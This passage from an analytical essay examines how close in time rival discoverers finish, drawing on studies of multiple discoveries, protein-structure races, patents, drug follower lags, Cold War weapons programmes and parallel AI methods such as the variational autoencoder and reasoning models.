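Suppose the dates when an input reaches different laboratories have a standard deviation of four years, and the times the laboratories then take to finish have a standard deviation of three. If both follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, two laboratories will finish 5.6 years apart on average. If the input reaches everyone on the same day, the average falls to 3.4 years. Faster communication could not reduce it any further, because the laboratories would still work at different speeds. Truncation has no such limit, because recorded gaps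 keep shrinking for as long as the delay does.

Whitty gives several examples from mathematics of an "unlocking idea", his term for an earlier result that made simultaneous discoveries possible. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann set out a plan for proving the prime number theorem, and two proofs appeared in 1896. In 1987 Peter Kleidman published a classification theorem, and around 2003 three independent proofs used it to settle a question about algebraic structures called Moufang loops. In 2005 Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım ended a stalemate of almost twenty years on how close together prime numbers can be, and in 2013 Zhang and Maynard independently made further advances.

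These cases support the idea that rivals depend on common inputs, but shared inputs alone don't easily explain the timing. In each case, the rivals had known the idea that made the work possible for between eight and 37 years, then finished at nearly the same time. If several equally able people start together and each has a constant chance of success, the average gap between the first two successes should be at least as long as the average wait for the first, and twice as long if there are only two people. If proofs of the prime number theorem had been arriving at an average rate of one every 37 years, the chance of a second within a year of the first would have been only about 3%.

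Such near ties may have at least three explanations. Further inputs may have arrived shortly before the proofs, so that the race effectively started later than the unlocking idea suggests. Whitty was also looking for simultaneous discoveries, so he had less reason to list unlocking ideas that led to a single proof. And truncation would hide many of the slower second proofs, because a mathematician who reads a proof of a theorem will usually work on something else. It is hard to say how much each contributed. The examples therefore show that shared inputs help bring rivals to the same problem, but not that shared inputs make rivals finish within a year of each other.

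### What the frequency of multiples suggests

Truncation and shared inputs both shorten recorded gaps, but they have opposite effects on how often multiples occur. Truncation makes multiples rarer, because more people hear of a rival's success and stop before they finish. In the table above, the share of multiples falls from 98% to 18% as the delay in hearing the news falls from twenty years to one. Shared inputs make multiples more common if that delay stays the same. In the example of the two laboratories, the probability that they finish within a year of each other rises from 11% to 19%.

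Potter's count is useful because, unlike the older lists, it includes inventions with only one inventor. He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had described, attempted or achieved the same thing. He counted an earlier description only if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. He applied the same condition to failed attempts, so he included Wilhelm Ostwald's unsuccessful work on making ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts alongside the process that Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed.

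Potter found multiple efforts of some kind for 105 of the inventions (55%), and multiple successes or near-successes for 72 (38%). For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. The share of inventions with multiple efforts did not change much between 1800 and 1970. The share with multiple successes or near-successes may have been lower in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but Potter thought the figures varied too much from decade to decade to be sure.

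Taken at face value, this counts against truncation as the only explanation. Suppose the delay in 1800 equaled the untruncated gap, so that 63% of inventions had a second success. If the delay had then fallen tenfold by 1970 and nothing else had changed, the figure would have dropped to about 10%, a change that would be hard to miss.

Gaps could have shrunk even though the trend is flat, because in the model the frequency of multiples depends only on *m* times *C*. If the delay fell tenfold while rivals' combined rate of success rose tenfold, the frequency would stay the same, but both the real and the recorded gaps would shrink tenfold. This is plausible because the number of scientists and engineers grew enormously over the period, and shared inputs would have raised *m* further. Alternatively, the effective delay may not have fallen much. Inventors often keep their work secret until they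 have a patent, and Lilienfeld's case suggests that work can go unnoticed even when communication is fast.

A slight fall in successes with little change in efforts would fit truncation fairly well, since people who hear of a success stop before finishing, but the attempts they have already made still count. But the sample, with only about eleven inventions per decade, is too small to test this properly. If the inventions were spread evenly over the period, about 112 would fall before 1900 and 78 after. The margin of error on the difference between the two shares would then be about 14 percentage points, so a fall from 42% to 32% could easily be noise.

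Using these categories as a test also has two problems. First, a near-success may be a rival who stopped on hearing that somebody else had won, and truncation removes such rivals from an ordinary list. Counting near-successes restores some of them, which could hide a real decline in completed second inventions. Second, Potter did not exclude rivals merely because they may have known about other efforts. More rivals presumably did know as communication improved, so the later multiples may be less independent than the earlier ones.

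The rates also depend on which inventions are counted. Potter's are much higher than those in the studies Clancy reviews, and he suspects this is partly because important problems attract more inventors. Rivals are also better documented for famous inventions. The rate could have stayed flat among the most important inventions while falling among ordinary ones, where fewer people were competing and a single piece of news could end the race.

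With those reservations, the 38% figure allows a rough estimate of the untruncated gap. If it were the share of inventions with an independent second success before the news arrived, *mC* would be about 0.48. The untruncated gap would then average about two years if the average communication delay was one year, and about ten years if it was five. The 38% includes near-successes, which raises the share and makes these estimates too short. The bigger uncertainty is the communication delay, which nobody has measured for these inventions.

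Potter has published his full list with his classifications, so someone could add the date of each working device and count only completed second inventions. If completed second inventions became rarer as the gaps shortened, truncation would be the more likely cause of the shorter gaps. If they became more common, or stayed as common despite faster news, that would suggest rivals really had moved closer together.

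## Gaps in modern papers, protein structures and patents

Researchers can now find multiples by applying a fixed rule to a database instead of collecting cases from histories. Databases usually give the month or day of each event, while the old lists give only a year. Databases also include rivals whom no historian would mention. But every rule limits how far apart in time two discoverers can be and still count, so a short average gap may be due more to the rule than to how close together the discoveries really were.

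### Papers that share the credit

When two teams make the same discovery, later scientists often cite both papers side by side so that the teams share the credit. Michael Bikard, who studies innovation, used this habit to find multiples. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he describes 10,927 pairs of papers that other authors regularly cite this way. Clancy says the pairs come from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and that the two papers in a pair tend to be published close together, often back to back in the same journal issue.

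Bikard gave exact figures for an earlier and smaller set in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (2013). He started with 42,106 articles from fifteen leading journals and listed the pairs of papers that they cited together. He kept a pair only if the two papers shared no author, appeared no more than one calendar year apart, and more than half of the articles citing either paper cited both. He then used software to check the text of those articles and kept the 720 pairs whose citations were always next to each other.

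The papers in these pairs came out 1.8 months apart on average. In 373 pairs they appeared in the same month, and 267 of those pairs shared an issue of the same journal. The average gap for the other 347 pairs works out to about 3.7 months.

The one-year limit does not explain why these gaps are so short. It applies to calendar years, so it allows a gap of almost two years, from January of one year to December of the next. Papers with random dates inside that limit would be about nine months apart on average. Bikard reasonably takes the much shorter figure as evidence that the pairs are real multiples.

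The citation rule is a bigger problem. If a team repeats a result three years late, other scientists will probably give most of the credit to the first team, even if the second knew nothing of the earlier work. Few later papers will then cite both together, so the pair will not qualify. Late rediscoveries would therefore be scarce in this collection even without a limit on dates.

Back-to-back publication shortens the recorded gaps further. Journals sometimes print two similar papers together so that both teams can share the credit, which makes the recorded gap zero however far apart the discoveries were. Readers are also probably more likely to cite two papers together if they were printed side by side, so the rule may pick up a disproportionate number of these pairs.

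Papers published on the same day may have been submitted weeks apart, as one of Bikard's cases shows. Three teams found that one kind of immune cell must be present during a first infection for another kind to respond properly to a second. One team submitted its paper to *Nature* on 3 December 2002, and the journal published it on 20 February 2003. The other two submitted theirs to *Science* 29 days apart, on 13 January and 11 February, and the journal published both on 11 April.

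All three teams had submitted before any of the papers appeared, so none could have copied the result from a rival's published paper, though they could have heard about it in other ways. When Bikard interviewed ten discoverers from his pairs, nine mentioned the rival paper without prompting, and the tenth said the other team had stolen his idea. Bikard's rule can show that other scientists split the credit, which doesn't prove that the teams were independent.

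### Protein structures finished in secret

The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, had better evidence that discoverers worked independently. They studied structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, mostly by firing X-rays at crystals. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive normally keeps the structure secret until the paper is published, two to six months after the deposit. If no paper is published, the archive releases the structure after a year.

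If a second team deposits its protein structure before the first team's is released, it cannot have used the first team's structure. Hill and Stein called this a race when the teams had worked on the same protein or a closely related one, and found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In one, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University were working on the same pair of linked proteins.

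| Event | Irvine | Leiden | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 14 September 2012 | 3 February 2012 | Leiden, by seven months |
| Deposit | 27 March 2013 | 3 April 2013 | Irvine, by 7 days |
| Release | 19 June 2013 | 21 August 2013 | Irvine, by 63 days |

Of these events, the deposit is the closest to a finished discovery, and the two teams' deposits were one week apart. The releases were nine weeks apart, presumably because one journal took longer than the other. The team that was ahead when Leiden collected its data did not finish first.

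Across the races, the losing team's structure was released an average of 0.36 years, or a little over four months, after the winner's. Because this gap is measured between release dates, it includes the journals' delays. It is close to the 3.7-month gap for Bikard's pairs from different months. Both sets of papers come mainly from the life sciences, and Hill and Stein found that journals took three to four months on average to accept a paper. The similarity may therefore reflect the time peer review takes more than the time between discoveries.

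Release dates also only approximate publication dates. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Hill and Stein report that only 49% of releases were within two weeks of the paper's publication. In the 99 races with publication dates for both teams, the order of publication matched the order of release 83% of the time, so the winner depends on which date is used in about one race in six.

The rules exclude the shortest gaps and some long ones. Hill and Stein dropped races in which the releases were less than two weeks apart, including pairs that a journal had published together. Their data therefore omit the closest finishes, which are the most common kind in Bikard's data. They also did not count a team as a racer if it finished after the winner's release.

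This upper limit largely determines the average recorded gap. Suppose every first team waited five months before release. Under the truncation model in the previous section, the recorded gap between deposits would average 2.3 months if the next team was typically one year behind, and 2.5 months if it was typically ten years behind.

Hill and Stein partly got around the limit by looking at teams that had collected their X-ray data but not deposited a structure when the winner's came out. Projects with the necessary dates included 1,778 of these teams and 979 losing teams that had already deposited. The strict rule therefore leaves out almost two-thirds of the losing teams known to have collected data by then.

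The teams that had not yet deposited released their structures an average of 2.13 years after the winner, about six times as long as the teams that had deposited. Yet they had started only slightly later, collecting their data an average of 1.6 years before the winner's release, compared with 1.7 years for those teams.

Some of these teams were presumably slower, but part of the delay was a choice. Once they knew they had lost, they tended to include more structures in their papers and write more about what the protein does. They were also more likely to use a technique that builds a new model from a similar public structure. Their 2.13 years is therefore a follower lag and does not show how long they would have needed if the winner had kept its result secret. The figure also excludes teams that gave up without depositing a structure.

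### What second place cost

Losing a race did less harm than scientists expected. Losing papers received 21% fewer citations over five years than winning ones, or 44% of the citations the two papers received together. About 85% of losing projects were still published. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected, on average, a citation penalty of 59%. They also put the chance of losing to a rival between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3% in the data, so they seem to have thought their rivals were much closer behind than they were.

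Losers received as many citations as the winner when the two releases were within a month of each other, but roughly half as many when they were about eight months behind. Hill and Stein caution that teams partly chose how long to take, so the delay may not have caused the whole difference.

Most of the penalty came from journals' decisions. Leading journals seldom accepted a paper after a rival had published the same structure, unless they were already reviewing it. When Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the citation penalty fell to 4%. A lead of a few months was therefore valuable mainly because editors treated it as important, and editors in another field might reward the same lead differently.

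Reputation also affected how citations were divided. A well-known team that beat a lesser-known one received 65% of their combined citations, but a lesser-known team that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

### Patents

Patent offices also have records of rival inventors. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied sooner. When two parties applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office could open an *interference*, a procedure to decide who had invented it first. Clancy describes how Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014. He uses their collection to estimate how common simultaneous invention is, but does not give the time between the rival filings.

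These cases could be a good source of gaps, because the office had to decide when each party made the invention, not just when it applied. But they would be a selective sample. An interference needed two parties with overlapping claims, so it could not include an inventor who saw the first patent and never applied. Some parties also settled or dropped their claims, which leaves it unclear whether they had invented the same thing.

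Patent records allow longer gaps than the protein data, because applications stay secret for longer. Since 2000, the US patent office has generally published applications 18 months after filing. Before that, it kept them secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. An inventor could therefore apply more than a year after a rival without being able to read the rival's application.

Even publication seems to stop few of these later applicants. Clancy reports that Lück and colleagues compared applications from just before and just after the change in 2000, and found that earlier publication reduced the number of later applications that overlapped with a pending one by only 5–15%. Rivals probably often don't hear of an invention until after the official period of secrecy has ended, as happened with Lilienfeld's transistor patent.

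However, close filing dates are weak evidence of independence. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied patents from engineers developing standards for mobile phones. The engineers met about every two months, and the organizers kept attendance lists and circulated the same documents to every firm. Kang and Bekkers compared pairs of patents from different firms to see when they were alike.

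Similar inventions were more likely when both firms had filed after the same meeting, and more likely still when the inventors had attended in person, which raised the likelihood by up to about five times. Two firms may file within weeks of each other because their engineers heard about the same problem, or the same half-formed solution, on the same day. The gap between their filings then mostly measures how much faster one firm turned that discussion into a patent application.

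### Multiples in citation networks

Two recent studies search for multiples in citation data, but neither one is designed to measure gaps. Li and colleagues looked for papers that displaced earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They measured this with the disruption index,

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ)/(*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ).

Here *N*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ is the number that cite only the references. An index close to one means the new paper has almost completely replaced its sources.

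Li and colleagues selected 12,564 influential papers from 1900 to 2020 with an index above 0.2. They grouped papers that shared the same most-cited reference and treated each group as a multiple. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reformulated a result that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931.

Church and Turing were only about a year apart, but the method does not require papers in a group to be close in time. A paper from 1936 and another from 1976 could belong to the same group if both displaced Gödel's, and the later author might well have read the earlier paper. Li and colleagues report how many papers each group contains, but not how many years separate them. Someone could work out the intervals from the papers' dates, but an interval would count as a gap only if the two discoveries were independent.

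The index can also miss very close pairs. Suppose a paper cites its companion in the same issue, and 80 of the 100 later papers that cite the first paper also cite the companion. Then *N*ⱼ is at least 80 and *N*ᵢ is at most 20, so the index is negative and the paper does not qualify. The method could therefore exclude two teams that published on the same day, even though it could include two that were forty years apart.

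Kojaku and his co-authors developed a measure that handles such pairs better. It uses an *embedding*, a kind of map on which a neural network places papers close together if later research cites them in similar ways. R&D World reports that they tested it on highly cited physics papers and that 64 of 80 candidate pairs were simultaneous discoveries.

This test checked whether the pairs matched, and it does not give a typical interval within a pair. R&D World also notes that the method cannot detect simultaneous discoveries in isolated communities that do not cite each other. Long gaps between independent discoverers seem most likely in those communities, because news takes longest to pass between them.

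### Why short gaps do not show that rivals are always close

Unlike the historical lists, the protein data can show how evenly matched rivals were. Teams from the world's top 50 universities made up 28% of winners and 22% of losers, and Hill and Stein found that the teams' characteristics explained little about who won. When two teams finished within a few months of each other, the order seems to have depended largely on luck, such as a failed experiment or a slow reviewer.

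But only about 5% of the structures in the archive were part of a race. The rest may have had a rival several years behind, or none. According to Clancy, 2.9% of the proteins in an earlier version of the study had more than one independent discoverer. If first teams waited five months before release, and every protein attracted rivals at the same constant rate, that share implies the second team would have been roughly 14 years behind on average.

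That average could be very misleading, because the same 2.9% would result if one protein in twenty had a rival who was typically six months behind and the others had no rivals. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the contested proteins seem to have been more important. Papers on them averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. A short gap may therefore be a fair guess for a problem that everyone in a field knows is valuable, but a poor guess for a typical problem.

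Clancy makes a similar calculation for science in general. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will have published it after twenty years. He warns that this treats all ideas alike and assumes the chance stays constant, when it might rise as the surrounding knowledge develops.

Wars and political divisions provide a rough check, because they can keep news from rivals for much longer than journal publication delays do. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different topics as the war went on, rather than making the same discoveries separately.

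The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for decades. Clancy quotes Borjas and Doran's account of Soviet research on probability that had no equivalent of the same size in the United States. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in the country who might know the answer, before he turned to a Soviet colleague whose compatriots had worked a great deal on such problems. These examples suggest that two large and capable communities without news of each other's work can be decades apart on problems that only one of them has chosen to pursue. They do not measure how long a determined rival would have taken, since the two sides often were not attempting the same things.

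## How long rivals took to follow in industry and in state programmes

Companies and governments often carry on after a rival has succeeded, because a second product can still sell and a second country's bomb can still deter. Follower lags therefore include many of the slower rivals that lists of multiples miss because of truncation, but they mix independent work with copying. A three-year lag could mean that a rival working alone was three years behind, or that it would have needed ten years alone but bought, stole or inferred the leader's method.

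### New products from 1887 to 1986

The broadest evidence on industry comes from Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*. They measured how long competitors took to begin entering the market after each of 46 major product innovations was introduced commercially in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years for products from around 1900 to 3.4 years for products from 1967–86.

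That is nearly a tenfold fall, but its size is uncertain. The study covered only 46 products over a century, so each period has only a few, and a few very long waits can dominate an average, as they did in the Ogburn–Thomas list. Later products also had less time to show a long lag. When the study came out in 2001, a product from 1986 could have had a lag of at most 15 years, and a product that still had no competitor had no lag to measure.

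Competitors may have entered sooner partly because the products changed. If the products of the 1970s were easier to make than those of 1900, or had bigger markets, lags would fall even if rivals had become no more capable. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* studies how quickly households adopted new products, and reports no remaining trend in that speed after controlling for purchasing power, demographics and the nature of the products.

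Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and partly to growing markets. DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, summarize the causes as more mobile skilled workers, faster spread of technical information, more potential entrants (especially foreign firms) and expanding markets. The first two make copying easier, while the last two put more people to work on the same product, whether or not they copy.

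If a firm kept its knowledge secret, only the extra entrants and bigger markets would shorten its lead. If Agarwal and Gort are right about the main cause, most of the fall from 33 years to 3.4 reflects easier copying, so the fall is weak evidence that the gaps between independent discoverers shrank.

### What copying saves

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield describes an attempt to measure how much easier it is to copy a product than to develop it. In a study published in 1981, he and his co-workers collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States, choosing the firms and products more or less at random. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated what imitation would take.

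The study compared how long innovators and imitators took to get from the start of applied research to the product's introduction. On average, imitation took about 70% as long as innovation and cost about 65% as much. But for about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40% as long as innovation or longer than innovation.

For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as the original work. Mansfield says this was often because the innovator had better know-how from long experience with related products. Patents do not disclose that kind of knowledge, and rivals could not easily get it elsewhere.

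Patents usually did little to slow followers. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying quicker and cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose its secrets.

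If the chance of imitation was the same every year, the figure of 60% within four years implies an average wait of 4.4 years and a median of three. As a rough comparison, that average is close to Agarwal and Gort's 3.4 years for a similar period, though the two samples counted different things.

The 70% figure compares the follower's working time with the innovator's. It does not by itself give the lag, which also depends on when the follower starts. If an innovator needs four years to develop a product, a rival that waits for the launch and then copies it in 70% of that time will be 2.8 years behind. A rival that starts one year after the innovator and works at the same speed, without copying, will be only one year behind.

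A rival that matches the first firm's product may still be behind, because the first firm may have improved its product in the meantime. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) cite earlier evidence from the aircraft industry on the importance of lead time and the learning curve, the improvement that comes with production experience.

### How soon rivals find out

A follower can start early only if it knows what the leader is doing. In a study published in 1985, Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to examine how quickly such information leaked. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Details of what a new product or process was and how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

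If development takes three years or more, a rival that hears of the project after 12 to 18 months learns of it well before the product goes on sale. If the rival can start at once and work as fast as the leader, it might finish little more than 12 to 18 months behind. Many rivals presumably could not do this, or did not think the project worth copying until it succeeded.

Citations suggest slower diffusion. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses the most common lag between a piece of work and later work citing it, and finds 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are compatible with Mansfield's shorter ones, because a citation appears only after someone has learned of the work, used it and published or patented something. Mansfield's figures are therefore the better guide to when a rival could begin, while the citation lags better indicate when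 it had results to publish or patent.

Firms also transfer technology deliberately. Mansfield reports that about 75% of the technologies American firms sent to subsidiaries in developed countries in 1969–78 were less than five years old, compared with about 27% in the 1960s. When technology reaches a country sooner, local engineers who later work for a competitor can probably learn it sooner.

### New drugs

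Drugs are a useful check on these trends because regulators record approval dates to the day. DiMasi and Paquette studied 72 drug classes whose first member won US approval between 1960 and 1998, and measured the time between the first and second approvals in each class. Drugs in the same class have a similar chemical structure or the same mode of action, and treat mainly the same conditions.

The average lag between the first drug in a class and its first approved follower fell from 8.2 years for classes that began in the 1970s to 1.8 years for those that began in 1995–8. The 8.2-year average leaves out two extreme cases, which would raise it to 10.5 years. One of them was tamoxifen, which had no approved follower for 19 years. Zantac followed the ulcer drug Tagamet after 5.8 years, and Zoloft followed the antidepressant Prozac after four.

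Long lags became rare. The lag was over ten years in 11 of the 20 drug classes from the 1960s and 1970s, but in only two of the 34 classes from 1980 to 1994, according to the dates DiMasi and Paquette list. Short lags also occurred in the earlier period. The second loop diuretic (a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water) was approved in January 1967, only six months after the first.

The data end in 2003, so newer classes had less time to gain a late follower, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. Every class from the 1970s and 1980s had at least 14 years to gain one. If we count only followers that arrived within 14 years, the average lag still falls from 7.5 years for the 1970s to 4.8 for the 1980s. For classes from 1995–8, DiMasi and Paquette searched for similar drugs still in development. Among the first drugs with no approved follower, they found candidates for only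 five.

The lag may have stopped falling since then. Later figures from the same research centre at Tufts University, reported in Applied Clinical Trials, show an average lag of nine years in the 1960s and 2.3 years in the 2000s. The 2.3 years is slightly longer than the 1.8 years for 1995–8, but the two studies may have defined their classes differently.

Approval dates have the same weakness as publication dates, because someone other than the discoverer controls them. US regulators approved the antibiotic Biaxin on 31 October 1991 and Zithromax, from the same class, the next day, but the one-day gap is almost no evidence of which company's research was ahead.

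### Whether the later drugs were copies

DiMasi and Paquette found that most of the later drugs in the classes of the previous decade were already in clinical trials before regulators approved the first drug in the class. DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, added patent filing histories and concluded that companies were racing each other, rather than waiting to imitate a rival's success, as critics who call the later drugs "me-too" drugs believe. A drug-industry association partly funded their work, and the industry has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates are a matter of record.

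The gap between rival drugs also seems to have narrowed. Mezher (2015), in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, reports on a Tufts study of 40 drug classes that began between 1998 and 2011. When regulators approved the first drug in a class, 66% of the later ones had already entered the first phase of human trials. In classes that began between 2005 and 2011, 90% had done so, and 57% had reached the third phase, usually the last before approval.

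Part of this pattern could arise because the sample ends in 2003. Drugs take years to test, so a company that began only after a rival's approval in 1997 would have struggled to win its own approval by then. The sample will therefore mostly contain followers that started early. The same problem could affect the more recent classes in the later study, depending on how it counted drugs still in development.

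Even when drug companies were really racing, their discoveries may not have been independent. A company that already had a drug in trials could not have been copying a rival's commercial success, but it could have read the rival's patents or heard about its early results. If drug companies' plans leak as quickly as those in Mansfield's survey, many of the companies in a race would have known about the first project for years. The lag between approved drugs is therefore best treated as a follower lag, though an unknown share of the work was independent.

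### Bombs and satellites

Governments have sometimes kept technical knowledge much more secret than companies do, and their rivals have sometimes been willing to spend almost any amount to catch up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how far ahead a leading AI project might be, and his table of past technology races includes the fission bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the satellite. The dates of the main events in these three races are well established.

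| Achievement | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, counting the 1953 test | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, counting the 1955 test | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |

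The hydrogen bomb has two possible lags because the Soviet Union tested two kinds of weapon. In the American device of 1952, radiation from a fission explosion compressed a separate stage of fusion fuel. Designers can make two-stage weapons enormously powerful. The Soviet device of 1953 instead had layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission core. It got only a minor part of its energy from fusion, and its yield was about 400 kilotons, against more than 10,000 for the American device. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage weapon in 1955, so 37 months is the better figure for how long it took to match the United States.

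The first air-dropped test of a two-stage bomb is a poor measure of who was ahead, because the United States already had two-stage bombs that its aircraft could carry before it dropped one in a test. A military planner might still prefer this measure to the 1952 test, since the American device tested that year was far too large for an aircraft to carry. By this measure the Soviet Union was six months ahead, having dropped its 1955 weapon from a bomber, while the United States did not conduct such a test until May 1956.

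### Espionage and knowing that it can be done

The Soviet fission bomb was not an independent discovery. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet leadership chose to copy that design for its first test instead of risking an untried one. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the programme a year or two, which implies that the lag would have been five or six years without it.

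Even a gap of five or six years would not be one between independent discoverers, because the Soviet Union would still have known that the bomb worked. The United States had used it on two cities, and in August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that described the general methods. Soviet physicists could then tell which routes to the bomb were worth funding.

The news also made the Soviet government want the bomb more. It had run a small research programme during the war, and it gave the work a special committee and priority for the country's resources only after Hiroshima. News of the American success made the Soviets work much harder instead of stopping. Keeping the American bomb secret for longer might have delayed the Soviet one by years, mostly because nobody in power would have seen the need to hurry.

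The two-stage hydrogen bomb is closer to an independent discovery. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the American design in early 1951, and Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues seem to have reached the same central idea in 1954. The tests were also about three years apart. Historians disagree about how much Soviet physicists gained from Fuchs's reports on earlier American work and from analysing the fallout of American tests, but the physicists certainly knew that the United States had exploded something of immense power. Without any such help, the gap would probably have been more than three years.

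The Soviet and American satellites were largely independent achievements. Neither side needed the other's rocket designs, and the American rocket was well advanced before the Soviet launch. But the four-month lag is hard to interpret, because a shared deadline brings finishing dates closer together. In the summer of 1955 both governments announced plans to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958.

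The US government's choice of project also affected the lag. In 1956 the Army had a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit, but the government had given the job to a separate project, Vanguard. After the Soviet launch it let the Army try as well, and the Army succeeded within three months of getting permission. The lag therefore reflects the government's delay in turning to the Army as much as any gap in engineering. The American satellite was also only a loose match for the Soviet one, since it weighed about 14 kilograms and the Soviet satellite about 84.

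### Industrial capacity and how much the follower wanted it

Knowing the basic science was not enough for rivals to follow quickly. In a study of the atomic bomb's development, Ord (2022) lists fission and the chain reaction among the basic concepts the bomb required. Physicists in Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were discussing both in 1939. Germany, where Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission, never came close to building a bomb.

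The Soviet bomb programme was slow compared with the imitators Mansfield studied. The US Army set up the Manhattan district, which ran its bomb project, in August 1942 and tested a bomb 35 months later. The Soviet special committee began work in August 1945, and its test came 48 months later. The Soviet Union therefore took about 1.4 times as long as the US, though the comparison is rough because both countries had done research before those dates. Mansfield's imitators took, on average, 0.7 times as long as the original innovators.

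The most likely reason for the difference is that the design was only a small part of the job. Even with stolen drawings, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, purify it and build reactors in a country that the war had devastated. Copying should save more time when the hard part is knowing what to make than when it is building the factories.

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew much of the bomb's design at first hand, but the United States ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union's first test and more than seven years after the United States'. Britain had less money than the Soviet Union and treated the project as less urgent.

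The order in which rivals succeed can change from one technology to the next, as it did with France and China. France tested a fission bomb in February 1960, more than four years before China, but China tested a hydrogen bomb first, in June 1967, and France followed in August 1968. China took 32 months to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb, compared with eight and a half years for France. China seems to have given the hydrogen bomb a higher priority, and French physicists took a long time to find a workable design.

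These cases are too few to give a typical lag, and they come from an unusual contest in which the second country was each time a superpower that believed its security or prestige was at stake. The third country could be much further behind. France became the third to launch its own satellite in November 1965, eight years after the first country did.

Tables of famous races also over-represent those in which a rival eventually succeeded. The United States landed people on the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet Union was trying to do the same but abandoned its programme in the 1970s, and no other country has landed anyone there. The lag is already more than 57 years, although the basic methods have been public for nearly all of that time.

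## Gaps measured between rival AI developers

Two intervals can be measured between AI developers. One is the gap between teams that independently invent the same method. The other is the *capability lag*, a follower lag measured as the time until a rival's model reaches the same score on a set of tests. Capability lags are fairly easy to measure, because developers release models on known dates and outsiders test them. Gaps between inventors are harder to measure, mostly because it is hard to show that the teams worked independently.

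### Methods that more than one team developed

The variational autoencoder is one of the clearest multiples in modern AI. It is a neural network that compresses data, such as pictures, into a few random variables and learns to generate new examples from them. Training a network means adjusting it in many small steps, which is awkward when one of its parts is a random draw. The solution was to move the randomness outside the part that training adjusts. Instead of drawing a variable *z* from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program draws ε from a standard bell curve and computes

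*z* = μ + σε.

Ordinary training methods can then adjust μ and σ.

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted their paper on the variational autoencoder on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind in London posted theirs 27 days later, on 16 January 2014. That left the DeepMind team very little time to do the work and write it up after the first paper appeared, and Kingma and Welling later wrote in their own paper that the other team had worked independently. The posting dates don't show when either team first had the method working. Any team six months behind would have seen these papers before finishing, so it would not be counted as an independent discoverer.

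Reasoning models are a more important but less clear case. These language models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, mostly by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer. OpenAI released its first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot released the reasoning models R1 and Kimi k1.5, respectively, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025.

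Both Chinese companies published their methods, which were very similar. Both relied heavily on problems whose answers a program could check, and neither used the more elaborate techniques that many researchers had expected to need, such as a second model to grade every step. Neither company could have copied the other's published paper. Under a rule like the one Hill and Stein used for protein structures, this would count as a multiple discovery with a gap of zero.

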